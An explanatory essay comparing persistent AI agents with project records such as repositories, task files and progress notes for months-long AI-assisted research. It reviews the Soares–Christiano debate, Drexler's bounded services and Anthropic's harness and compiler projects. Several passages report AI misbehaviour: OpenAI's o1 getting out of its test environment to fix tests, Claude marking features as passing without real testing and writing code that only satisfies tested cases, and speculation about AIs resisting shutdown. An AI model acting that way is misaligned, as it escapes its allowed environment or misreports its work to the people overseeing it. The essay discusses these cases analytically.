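# Persistent codebases and notes versus persistent agents in long AI research projects

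## What has to persist for a months-long project to hold together?

In some software and research projects, large language models now do much of the work, including writing code, running experiments, reading the output and proposing what to try next. A research project can last months, but a model works on it for minutes or hours at a time and starts each session with nothing from the last one except what is supplied from outside the model. Whoever sets up the project has to decide what will preserve the work between sessions.

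Either a persistent agent or a project record can hold a months-long project together. A *persistent agent* is an AI system that keeps its own memory and aims throughout the project. A *project record* is everything about the project stored outside the model, such as code and its change history, notes, results and a task list. With a project record, many short-lived runs of a model each read the record, do some work and add to it.

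### What a model has to work with

A model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, hold what it has learned about subjects such as grammar, chemistry or Python. Everything else has to arrive through the *context window*. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, defines the window as the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can use in one call, input and output together. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for Claude users, explains that whatever Claude knows either came from training or is part of the current context. If the project produced a result last Tuesday, after the model was trained, the model can use that result only if someone puts it in the window.

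The calls are also *stateless*, meaning nothing from an earlier call remains unless the next call supplies it again. In the sequence Bolin describes, a program sends the user's request to the model, which returns either an answer or a request for a tool, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends all of it back. The text grows with each round until the task ends or the window fills up. A chat assistant seems to remember how a conversation began because the program keeps sending it the beginning. Providers cache the computation for repeated text, but that only makes re-sending it cheaper. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) adds that no computation happens between turns and that each conversation is separate from all the others. That paper is two years old, but Anthropic's current developer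 documentation still describes its main interface as stateless by default.

The *harness* is the ordinary software that calls the model, runs its tools and selects its input. Willison (2026) quotes Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI engineer, who defines an agent as a model plus a harness. An agent in this common industry sense may last only five minutes, so calling a system an agent doesn't mean it persists.

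An *instance* is one running copy of a model, working on one conversation or task. Hundreds of instances can share the same weights without having access to one another's work. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what counts as an individual in these systems, reports that the philosopher David Chalmers divides them more finely, into the model, the hardware that runs it, the "virtual instance" (the model as it runs on a single conversation, on whatever hardware) and the thread, a chain of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. What engineers call an instance is close to his virtual instance. A *session* is one stretch of work by an instance, from its opening prompt to its end, but Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses "session" for the stored log of everything that happened, which can outlive any instance.

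Context windows have grown a great deal. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists models that take up to a million tokens, but it also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills. A harness can make room by replacing earlier text with a summary (compaction) or by starting an empty session that reads a handoff file (a context reset), but either method may lose some detail.

Engineers could instead write a project's findings into the model's weights. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, notes that such changes can survive across sessions, but that memory inside the model is often less transparent and harder to edit safely than memory outside it. The remaining option is external storage, which *AI Meets Brain* (2025) lists as the third place for a model's memory, after the weights and the context window. Storage helps only if the relevant information was saved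 and the harness or the model copies it back into the window. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that active hypotheses and unfinished plans are lost when the window resets unless the system has written them out.

### Four jobs

Keeping a long project coherent involves several different jobs, and one case shows them fairly clearly. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product that a team at OpenAI built with Codex, starting from an empty repository (a shared, versioned store of files) in late August 2025. Five months later the repository held about a million lines of code, none of them typed by a person. Three engineers, later seven, had directed the work through some 1,500 merged changes. Single runs on one task regularly lasted more than six hours, which is long for a model but a small fraction of the five-month project.

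The easiest job is *remembering results*, meaning what the team has tried and what happened. The OpenAI project kept most of this record in its code, its tests, and a document that graded each part of the product and tracked the gaps.

The project also has to *keep to a direction*, because an agent can do sensible work in a session without advancing it. Lopopolo's team kept plans in the repository, sorted into active and completed, and the engineers set the priorities.

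*Knowing why earlier choices were made* requires a fuller record, because the finished code shows what the team chose but seldom what it rejected. The team's plans for complex work therefore included decision logs. Lopopolo gives the example of a Slack discussion in which people agree on how to structure the code. If nobody records the outcome in the repository, the agent won't know about it, and neither would an employee who joined three months later.

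People and models can write results, plans and reasons into a file, but the last job, *noticing when the direction should change*, requires judgement. Somebody or something has to exercise that judgement at the right moment with the right evidence in view. Evidence that an approach has failed can sit in a results folder for weeks before anyone draws the conclusion. At OpenAI this job fell largely to people; Lopopolo's summary is "Humans steer. Agents execute."

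Software can prompt an agent to reconsider its approach, at least on a small scale. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a harness in which one agent designed web pages and another graded them. After each grading, the first agent had to choose between refining its design and trying a different one. For the website of an invented Dutch museum, it produced nine versions of a conventional dark landing page, then dropped that approach and built a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms. The engineer sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. These runs took up to four hours, and the grader used criteria the engineer had written beforehand. A research question that slowly stops being worth asking is a harder case because no fixed set of criteria covers it.

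The OpenAI project is evidence that short agent runs and a good record can sustain work on a large piece of software for five months, with people steering. But OpenAI sells Codex, and the project did not compare this arrangement with any other. Lopopolo says the team does not yet know how well the structure of such a codebase holds up over years.

### Where the memory sits and where the goal sits

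Discussions of long-running AI systems often treat memory and goals as one thing, and current definitions encourage this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of systems that carry information across sessions, defines an agent as always-on if it has an identity that survives restarts, owns lasting information that it can change, and can use that information in later actions. A program that runs once a day can meet these conditions, but one that wipes its memory between requests cannot, even if it never stops running. A coding assistant that stores a repository's conventions and past fixes also qualifies, but the definition doesn't specify where the assistant's goal comes from.

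Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* makes an older, different distinction, based on a system's aims and their extent. As LessWrong summarises it, an AI service delivers bounded results for a task with bounded resources in bounded time, whereas an agentic general intelligence pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period. The distinction doesn't specify where either kind of system keeps its notes. Under the two definitions, a coding assistant with a year of stored conventions and one small task per session is both an always-on agent and a service.

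Besides the weights and the context window, a model's memory may sit in a private file that the model keeps for its own later use, or in the shared project record. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, has both. According to Anthropic's documentation, people write instruction files that a team shares through version control, and Claude separately writes notes for itself from the corrections it receives. The harness loads both at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives outside developers something similar, a directory of files that Claude can create, read, update and delete. "Private" here means that the model is the file's author and main reader. People can usually open such files, but they can't read some stored memory. Bolin reports that Codex's newer form of compaction includes an encrypted item in place of a plain summary.

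A project's goal may sit in a person's instruction, in a task file, or in the model's dispositions, the tendencies that training has left in its weights. It can also move between these places. In the March 2026 work at Anthropic, an engineer typed one sentence asking for a program to make retro video games, and a planning agent expanded it into a specification with sixteen features, including sound and music, which the sentence had not mentioned. The other agents then built to that specification. Dispositions can affect the work without being written in any file. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to wrap up too soon as it neared what it took to be the end of its context window, though nobody had instructed it to. Anthropic's engineers countered this with context resets, which continued the work in a fresh session with an empty window. They dropped the resets with a later model,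 Claude Opus 4.5, which largely lacked the tendency.

Dispositions also matter because a goal in a task file directs a project only as far as the model is disposed to follow the file. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Claude treats instruction files as context, and nothing enforces them. If two instructions conflict, Claude may follow either.

### An invented study in 300 sessions

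In an invented example, two researchers want to know whether a small language model can learn arithmetic from less data with a new training method that shows it easy examples before hard ones. The study takes three months and 300 sessions.

- In session 12 the method reaches the target score with 20 per cent less data.
- In session 40 the runs with a higher learning rate (larger adjustments to the weights at each step) collapse, and the study drops that setting.
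- In session 95 an instance repairs a fault in the code that loads the data. The fault had caused the collapse in session 40.
- In session 180 the 20 per cent gain disappears once the ordinary method has had equally careful tuning.

Somebody has to remember the result from session 12 and keep the project on course between sessions, despite tempting side projects such as making the training code faster. The repair in session 95 removes the reason for the choice in session 40, but only someone who knows that reason can see that the higher learning rate is worth trying again. After session 180, the researchers are probably asking the wrong question, because how much data the method saves now matters less than why the saving disappears with careful tuning.

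If each session produces 200,000 tokens of text, the whole study comes to 60 million tokens. That is sixty times the largest window in Anthropic's list, so even a single continuous agent cannot hold it all in context. Notes must be selected too, because a 2,000-token note per session, about three pages, would add up to 600,000 tokens by the end and fill more than half of a million-token window before any work began.

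The table shows where each piece would be kept in three arrangements: (a) one continuous agent, (b) fresh sessions with a shared repository, and (c) fresh sessions with a private memory file.

| | (a) One continuous agent | (b) Fresh sessions, shared repository | (c) Fresh sessions, private memory file |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge of machine learning | Weights | Weights | Weights |
| The step now in progress | Context window | Context window | Context window |
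| The result of session 12 | The agent's own history, by now in condensed form | Results file and history of changes | Memory file, if the instance noted it |
| The reason for the choice in session 40 | The agent's condensed history | Decision log, open to everyone on the project | Memory file, in the model's own selection and wording |
| The goal | The opening instruction, plus what the agent has since made of it | Task file that researchers and instances both read and edit | The researchers' prompt for each session, plus any aims in the memory file |
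| Who can notice after session 180 that the question is wrong | The agent, or a researcher who follows its reports | Any researcher or instance that reviews the record | The next instance, or a researcher who opens the file |

Arrangement (c) lies between the other two. Every session starts empty and relies on text files for information about earlier work, as in (b), but the model decides what to keep in that record and the researchers work from something else, as in (a). If the researchers move the memory file into the repository and correct it every week, the arrangement becomes more or less (b). It comes close to (a) if they stop reading the file and let it accumulate aims as well as facts, even though no instance lasts longer than an afternoon.

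The harness provides part of the continuity in (a), because even a continuous agent is a series of separate calls to a stateless model. In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, if the harness crashes mid-task, a new one reads the stored log and resumes from the last event. Unlike the alternatives, (a) has every later call draw on a single continuous history, written mostly by the agent itself.

### Two questions

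A long project needs a persistent agent if any of the four jobs would be impossible, or clearly worse, without one. The answer may differ for memory and goals, because a project could depend on an unbroken history and still take all its aims from people. OpenAI's five months with Codex are evidence against the claim that every long software project needs a persistent agent, but software has tests that can show whether a change works. Research has fewer such checks, and a large part of it is deciding what is worth doing next, which the OpenAI engineers kept for themselves. It is also disputed whether a single system that runs on files and sessions in this way already counts as an agent.

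The second question is which arrangement is easier to oversee, meaning that a responsible person can see what the project is doing and change its course. In the invented study, a researcher working under (b) can rewrite the task file after session 180, and session 181 will start from the new question. Under (a), she can send the agent a message, but its long history will still contain the old question many times. Under (c), she can rewrite her prompt, but the old question may remain in a memory file she has never opened. Even under (b), she knows only what the next instance will read, so she still has to check what it does.

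## Does succeeding at long projects require a lasting agent with goals?

In November 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, claimed that being able to finish long tasks is nearly the same thing as having wants. On a strong reading, this means a project record can never replace a persistent agent, because anything that completes a three-month study is itself a persistent agent. Commenters argued about the claim at length, and it conflicts with an older view that research is a collection of limited jobs that no single agent has to be responsible for.

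### Soares's argument

Soares defines a system as wanting an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and past many kinds of obstacle, whatever goes on inside it. He illustrates this with a kitchen blender, an example he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out the oranges someone had put in, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might fairly start to talk about its goals. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, and a chess program shows some of this behaviour because it reaches checkmate however its opponent plays.

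From there the argument takes four steps.

1. A long project aims at a particular, hard-to-reach result in a large world that nobody can fully observe, and that world will produce surprises.
2. A system that heads for a new target after each surprise won't reliably reach the one it started with.
3. A system that reliably succeeds at long projects must therefore keep turning back to the same target, whatever gets in the way.
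4. Turning back to the same target past many obstacles is what wanting means under the definition.

Soares concludes that AI succeeding at long tasks without more wants would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". He also calls the point almost tautological. That seems right, because the last step follows from the definition, so the argument depends mostly on the premise about surprises. The invented study of 300 sessions fits that premise. Its runs collapsed in session 40 and its main result disappeared in session 180. If work had shifted to making the training code faster after either setback, the study would never have answered its question.

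Soares argued in an earlier comment that the argument can't be avoided by writing the whole plan in advance for any competent worker to follow. A complete plan for a series of biology experiments would need a branch for every possible result, and for every result of the follow-up experiments. Often the right response to a surprising result is to rethink the subject, so the planner would have to do that rethinking for thousands of results that never occur. Even chess is too big for such a plan. Realistically, a planner can either include a step that amounts to "run a thinking system here" or ask to see each new result and suggest the next move.

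Files cannot steer a project by themselves, because something has to read the latest results and think again. But a fresh session working from a repository does something very close to suggesting the next move after each result. Soares doesn't deny that this could work. He objects that calling the system an adviser doesn't settle whether it is safe, since people would still need to know what the model suggesting the moves is aiming at.

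His second claim, for which he admits he offers even less argument, is that an AI need not pursue the target its developers trained it on or the one its users asked for. Early humans wanted good meals and friends who admired them, and pursuing those things led them to leave many descendants until humans invented birth control. An AI might likewise pursue various things that only correlated with its target during training, and people who tried to shut it down would be an obstacle to getting them. His warning depends on this second claim, because a system that strongly pursued whatever its current instructions specified would satisfy the four steps without being dangerous in this way.

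### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, replied that a system can be good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X. His test is to ask the same system about a different outcome, Y. If it applies the same skill to Y, it understands which actions lead to which outcomes, and the goal belongs to the person asking. If it keeps pushing for X, it wants X in the sense that matters for AI risk.

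Soares had named a long series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing as something the AI of 2023 couldn't do well. Christiano thought this was a weak example. A writer, human or machine, can decide what will happen and then write the story, hinting at events already in the notes. The session that writes chapter 3 doesn't need a lasting desire to plant a hint, because it can read in the outline that the gardener turns out to be the thief in chapter 40.

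That answers the example, but it doesn't carry over well to research. Soares's argument depends on surprises, and a novel has hardly any that the author didn't choose, so nothing in chapter 20 can prove the outline wrong. The researchers in the invented study, however, could not decide in advance that the 20 per cent gain would survive careful tuning.

Another participant suggested asking the system again after each surprise. He saw no great difference between asking for the best action once and asking many times as events unfold. He also sketched a way to train an AI for a six-month project. A person would review an hour of its work at a time and rate how well each action seemed to serve the project's objective. The AI might then learn to aim for steps that a reviewer finds promising rather than for the result six months away. Reviewers will sometimes prefer the wrong step, so this could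 reduce performance, and he left open by how much.

He compared this arrangement to a company, which can pursue a plan for years without every employee caring about it. A critic objected that employees do want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own bosses. He agreed, but doubted that any of those desires has to be about the distant future.

One defender of Soares's view held that wants supplied by a prompt are still wants. On this account, a language model with a suitable prompt, in a harness that keeps calling it, already wants things to a modest degree, and later systems will want them more strongly. The defender treated whether people can see and change those wants as an important but separate question. Christiano objected that this argument can switch between two meanings of "want". If every system that completes a long task wanted the result by definition, we can't infer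 from this whether it will undermine tests or resist correction, because its user can give it a different prompt.

Christiano has the stronger argument, because Soares's first claim is true under the broad definition but then doesn't imply any danger. Christiano still expects that a system which earns high reward across many situations during training is particularly likely to want reward, or something that regularly comes with it. He thinks this tendency grows with general competence and has little to do with the length of the task. If he is right, a model that only ever works for an afternoon could also have worrying wants.

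Soares was explaining why 2023 models were poor at long tasks and also showed few wants. Christiano pointed out even then that models were getting better at longer tasks, and that people who expected wants to come with that ability should adjust their views a little each time none appeared. OpenAI's five-month software project adds evidence about ability but provides less about wants, because engineers set the priorities and did much of the work of steering the project back to its target.

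One commenter tried to turn the dispute into a forecast, giving a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 an AI could write novels that judges would prefer, at least half the time, to a random novel from an American bookshop. If one could, he gave an 85 per cent chance that AIs basically as tool-like as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could do it. The date has passed, but even a clear result on the novels would not have settled the dispute, because nobody had agreed how to measure "tool-like".

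### Research as a set of bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) notes that people already divide research and development into tasks, which they can inspect, rearrange and automate one at a time. If AI can gradually take over human tasks in general, that includes the tasks of AI research. Better AI then speeds up the work of making better AI. The whole process of tools, tests and people improves, and no one system has to rewrite itself.

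Drexler's examples were modest ones from 2017 or earlier, in which researchers used automated search to find better neural network designs, training algorithms and hyperparameters (the settings that control training). People still had to define what each search should cover. He expected fundamental ideas to depend on human insight for some time, while machines took over more of the implementation and testing. The endpoint of this development is what he calls comprehensive AI services, a range of services that together cover nearly every task, including developing new services.

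Drexler's (2018) talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, which has the same title as the report, describes AI systems as doing something that someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". The result is also bounded, since the job ends when a definite product is delivered. Bounded resources are a fixed allowance of things such as computing power, money and access. Bounded time means that the job stops and the system has no stake in what happens afterwards. In the invented study, "repair the fault in the data-loading code, on one machine, by this evening" is a bounded task, while "Establish that this training method works, using whatever you need" has no clear limit on the result, resources or time.

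These limits don't restrict what the system knows. Drexler's favourite example is translation. A system that translates chemistry books does better if it understands chemistry, history and human motives, perhaps far better than any person does. But it doesn't need a plan for the world beyond the translation, and he sees little to gain from describing it as an agent that wants the future to go a certain way. He argues that drives such as self-preservation and acquiring resources come with final goals that are indefinite in scope and extend indefinitely into the future. A system optimised for a task with an end need not develop those drives, however intelligent it is.

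Drexler counts self-driving cars as agents and calls agents useful products, as long as they pursue bounded tasks with bounded goals. For decisions with large consequences, he would have the system offer people options with different trade-offs and let them choose. After session 180, for example, an instance might set out what it would take to investigate why the gain disappears and what it would take to try a harder kind of arithmetic, and the researchers would pick one. This covers the job of noticing when the direction should change, but only by giving much of that job back to people.

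The difficulty is in coordinating the bounded tasks, because a person or system must decide which one comes next. Drexler's report allows for services that coordinate other services, but a coordinator whose job is to finish the study has a three-month task and must handle every surprise along the way. Soares's argument applies to that coordinator almost unchanged. The project may still avoid a lasting agent if people do the coordinating, or if each session uses the record to make one bounded choice. But dividing research into bounded tasks doesn't show that choosing among them can be divided as easily.

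Later developments also weakened part of Drexler's picture. Developers now train a foundation model, one large general model that they can adapt to many jobs at small extra cost. Many readers had taken the report to predict that developers would train a separate system for each task, starting with the cheapest to automate. More than four years after the report, one critic illustrated the difference with invented figures. If automating each task cost a trillion dollars, automation would spread slowly. If a general model cost $999 billion and each further task only $1 billion, automation could spread very quickly once that model existed. The critic credits Drexler with foreseeing millions of AI systems instead of one unified system, and still expects some specialisation because smaller models cost less to run.

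A foundation model can still do a bounded task, such as translating a page or repairing a fault, and then stop, as coding sessions do every day. But these sessions are less independent of one another than Drexler's separate services would have been. If the same model does the work in session 95 and reviews it in session 96, it may miss the same mistake both times. The 300 sessions also share any disposition that training left in the weights, so a project can have a lasting tendency even if no instance persists and there is no private memory.

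### Will competition favour agents anyway?

Even if bounded services can do research, people may not choose to use them that way. In 2016 Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems which only give advice will lose out to systems which act. His economic reason is that people are slow. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, puts a limit on what speeding up the other steps can achieve. If people account for a share *h* of the total time and the rest of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

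1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*),

which can never exceed 1/*h*. Suppose that in the invented study the researchers spend 18 of the 90 days reading results and rewriting the task file, while the sessions wait. Sessions that run ten times faster cut the study to about 25 days. No improvement in the sessions can bring it below 18. The faster the models become, the more it costs to wait for the researchers, and the more tempting it is to let the model decide.

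Branwen also thinks people stop being useful for checking AI's work. When chess players first competed with computer assistance, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, he writes, the human partner's mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Unlike an open research question, however, chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so people may remain useful in research for longer.

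His other reason is that a system that can choose its actions can also direct its own learning by choosing which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. AlphaGo first learned to predict human Go moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Similarly, a trial that can adapt to early results often needs far fewer observations than one with a fixed design. In research, a worker who picks each experiment based on the results of the last one will usually beat a worker with a fixed list.

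Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent does at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting helps. His reason is that an agent can always decline to act and so behave as a tool. One reply to the essay accepts that people will build agents but argues that most of their intellectual ability comes from very large models trained on fixed data, and that the parts that act are comparatively lightweight.

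The essay, however, is about acting versus advising and barely covers how long an agent should last. A coding instance that runs experiments for six hours and then stops is an agent in Branwen's sense, and a good one would have most of the advantages he lists. His learning argument requires the next choice to depend on earlier results, which a session can read from a file. To justify a persistent agent, he would also need to show that the disadvantages of starting afresh outweigh the benefits. His economic argument is a stronger case against human steering than against the repository, because competition could remove the researchers from arrangement (b), fresh sessions with a shared repository, without changing the sessions or the files.

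A short companion argument, *Tools want to become agents*, describes how a tool's advice can lead to agency. If someone asks a tool for the best plan within its controller's resources, those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most effective of them. The best plan may therefore be to use the AI as an agent. In the invented study, an AI asked for a plan might well recommend handing the remaining two months to one continuous agent. The researchers can still refuse, as long as they are still reading the plans.

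In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, Soares has since argued that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wants docile tools. He cites an incident in which OpenAI's model o1 got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is the kind of obstacle removal he described in 2023, but it happened during a test rather than a months-long project. The incident supports the link between ability and drive without showing that either requires a long-lasting agent.

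*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit plan for doing science without an agent. Its proposed "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain data and estimate how probable an answer is, given those theories. It would keep no memory between queries. In each research cycle, the system would propose experiments likely to discriminate between competing theories, people would perform or simulate them, and the new data would start the next round. No one has yet shown that this works at scale, but the plan describes in detail how a project could advance while the model starts afresh each time. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and having outside software carry out the answers. Many coding harnesses work in a similar way,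 so statelessness alone would not satisfy Bengio and colleagues.

### Steering, location and lifespan

People in this debate conflate three separate claims: that some process must keep steering a long project back to its target, that this process must take place inside one model, and that it must be long-lived.

Soares's argument supports the claim about steering well. If results keep differing from what the people or models working on a project predicted, and the project still reliably reaches its target, something must have kept correcting its course. None of the critics disputes this.

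However, steering back to a target keeps a project on course only if the researchers have chosen a target that allows for unwelcome results. If the target is to show that the new method saves data, a process that keeps returning to it will respond to session 180 by searching for settings that bring the 20 per cent gain back, which is bad science. If the target is to find out whether the method saves data, the lost gain is an answer, and returning to the target helps the project.

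Soares's argument does not establish that the steering must happen inside one model, because his definition of wanting refers only to behaviour and so applies to whatever system an observer chooses to look at. Two researchers, a repository and 300 short sessions will together get past many obstacles to reach an answer, so the group wants that answer in Soares's sense. Even if that makes the group an agent, it does not show what any one model instance wants.

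The argument needs a further premise to conclude that the steering happens within one model, and the debate offers three candidates. First, responding well to a setback may take judgement that can't be divided among sessions and people. Soares's point about planning lends this some support, since whoever rethinks the study after session 180 must understand a good deal of it at once. But a capable instance could do that in an afternoon, working from a good record and the aim given in the task file. Second, competition may push people out and leave the steering to models, as Branwen expects. That is a forecast about what people will choose, and it doesn't apply to a project that can wait for its researchers. Third, training for long tasks may give models targets of their own. Soares and Christiano both take this seriously, though Christiano ties it to reward and general competence.

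The claim that the agent itself must last has the least support. Bengio and colleagues argue that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state to keep track of the goal. Soares's argument requires this too, because a target that vanished at the end of each session could not guide the next one. But a line in a task file can be that state. The target has to last for three months, but an instance that reads it can end after a few hours. To show that the agent must last as long as the target, one would have to show that each fresh start loses something the project needs and notes can't preserve, such as a sense of which results to distrust. Experiments can test whether this happens.

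A lasting goal could also be in the model's weights, in which case every new instance would have it. Deleting the private memory file or shortening the sessions would not remove it. Christiano's question about X and Y suggests a simple test. After session 180, the researchers replace the old question in the task file with the new one, change nothing else, and check whether the model pursues the new question or returns to the old one over the next few sessions. If it returns to the old one, the cause could be old notes elsewhere in the repository, so the researchers would have to repeat the test without those notes before attributing the result to the model.

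## How do repositories and progress files carry work between sessions?

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long coding project to one staffed by engineers who work in shifts and remember nothing of the previous shift. The post describes a handover routine that relies on a few text files and a history of changes. People at Anthropic have since used similar routines to build a C compiler, write a cosmology program and translate half a million lines of code into another language. In all of these projects, files let new sessions continue earlier work, but the projects also depended on tests and on a person who had decided what the result should be.

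### A routine for changing shifts

Anthropic's engineers first ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop, with compaction to free space in its context window, and asked it to build a clone of claude.ai, the company's chat website. The result fell short of production quality in two main ways.

Early in the project, an instance tended to attempt the whole app at once and run out of context halfway through a feature it hadn't documented. The next instance had to guess what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the basic app to work again. Compaction didn't reliably prevent this, because the summary didn't always contain clear instructions. Later in the project, an instance would see that a lot already worked and declare the job finished, because the code didn't show what was missing.

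The engineers' remedy was to give the first session a different prompt, which asks the instance to prepare the project for its successors. That session produces:

- a setup script that starts the app
- a feature list, which for the claude.ai clone had more than 200 entries, each with steps for checking the feature and an initial mark of "failing"
- a progress file, where each session logs what it did
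- a first commit (a saved set of changes with a message) in git, the version-control program that keeps the repository's history.

Every later session follows much the same steps:

1. Confirm which folder it is in, since it may edit only the files there.
2. Read the progress file and the recent commit messages.
3. Read the feature list and choose the most important unfinished feature.
4. Run the setup script and check the basics. For the clone, this meant opening a new chat, sending a message and getting a reply.
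5. Build that one feature and test it.
6. Mark the feature as passing, commit the change and add a summary to the progress file.

Step 4 is there because an instance that builds a new feature on a broken app will probably make the fault worse. The commits in step 6 give later sessions a working version to go back to.

The feature list is the main defence against stopping too soon, but it works only if the features marked complete actually work. Claude tended to mark them without proper testing. It would run small tests of the code, or send a request to the server, and miss that the feature didn't work for someone using the website. The engineers gave it a tool for controlling a browser and told it to test as a human user would. They report a dramatic improvement but give no figures. Claude still couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes through this tool, and features that relied on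 them tended to have more bugs.

The engineers also had to protect the list from the instances using it. An instance may change only the mark that records whether a feature passes, and the prompt states that removing or editing tests is unacceptable. The engineers stored the list as JSON, a strict format for structured data, because Claude was less likely to overwrite it inappropriately than a file of ordinary formatted text. An Anthropic prompting guide for models of that period makes a similar division between structured files for test results and free text for progress notes. It also warns that Claude can focus so much on passing tests that it writes code that works only for the tested cases.

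The post calls the agent in the first session an "initializer agent" and those in later sessions "coding agents". According to a footnote, they differ only in their opening prompt and share tools, a system prompt and a harness. Each role therefore persists between sessions as an opening prompt that the harness can give to any instance.

Anthropic's post demonstrates the routine on web apps but doesn't compare it with an alternative. It leaves open whether specialised agents for testing or tidying code would do better, and suggests that some of the lessons could probably apply to scientific research.

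Anthropic has since added other ways to carry information between sessions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* lists memory, artifacts and skills beside the older instruction file, CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns and revises the memories. This separate process selects what to keep after the sessions, whereas in the 2025 routine the instance that has just done the work writes the note.

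### Sixteen instances and a C compiler

The 2025 routine runs one instance at a time. In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Carlini described running 16 at once on a shared repository in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He asked them to write a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a processor can run, from scratch in the programming language Rust. It had to be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

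The harness was a short shell script that started a new Claude session with the same prompt each time the previous one ended. The prompt described the problem and told Claude to break it into small pieces, keep track of its work, choose what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. The loop had no stopping condition, but one instance accidentally ended its own loop by killing every running shell on its machine.

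Each instance worked on its own copy of the repository, in its own container (an isolated software environment). To claim a task, it wrote a text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", into a shared folder. If two instances claimed the same task, git forced the second to choose another. After finishing, an instance merged the others' changes into its copy, sent its own work to the shared repository and deleted its claim file. Changes often conflicted, but Carlini says Claude could resolve the conflicts.

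The instances had no coordinating agent, no other way to communicate and no procedure for managing high-level goals. An instance usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. Because every session began in a fresh container, he told the instances to maintain extensive guides to the code and to update progress files frequently. An instance stuck on a bug often kept a running document of failed approaches and remaining tasks.

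Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the instances' environment. He kept test output to a few lines and sent the details to log files, because pages of output would fill the context window. He also found that Claude, which can't tell how much time has passed, would spend hours running tests if left alone. The harness therefore offered a fast option that ran a random 1 or 10 per cent of them. Each instance ran the same sample every time, so it could tell when it had broken something. The samples differed between instances, so together they covered everything.

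Some instances had ongoing jobs, such as improving the compiler's speed, criticising its design or writing documentation. One merged duplicate code, because language models often write a function that already exists elsewhere in the project. A progress file doesn't prevent this unless it mentions the function.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the instances produced a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, passes 99 per cent of most compiler test suites, and can compile and run the video game Doom.

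#### Why the kernel stopped all 16

While the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, the work was easy to divide because each instance could take a different test. Once it passed 99 per cent of them, each instance worked on compiling a different small open-source program. Compiling the kernel, however, was a single task. Every instance ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 instances made no more progress than one would have.

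Carlini got them making progress again with a *test oracle*, a trusted check of whether the work is right. His oracle was GCC, an established compiler that compiles the kernel correctly. A kernel build can use different compilers for different source files, so the new test harness compiled a random majority of the files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in Claude's share of the files. If it broke, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. For example, if one of 64 files were faulty and each trial ruled out half of the remaining files, six trials would find it.

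Because the selection was random, different instances found different bugs in different files and could work in parallel again. Eventually, Claude's compiler handled every file. Some pairs of files still failed together even though each worked on its own, and finding those pairs took a further systematic search.

#### Where new features broke old ones

Near the end, Claude frequently broke existing features when it added new ones. Carlini built an automatic check on each commit and enforced it more strictly, but this only partly solved the problem. He tried hard to remove several remaining limitations, but new features and fixes still often broke working code. He concludes that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6, the model he was using.

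Claude's compiler could not produce small enough code for the old 16-bit mode in which x86 machines start booting Linux. The code for this stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes, and the compiler produced more than 60, so it relied on GCC for that stage. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. Even with all optimisations on, the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than GCC's with all optimisations off.

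A continuous agent would have had much the same difficulty getting past the ceiling. An agent that has read only part of the code can't know everything that depends on the lines it changes, and at roughly ten tokens a line, 100,000 lines would fill even a million-token window. The model also mattered. Carlini had used the same project to test earlier models, and Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

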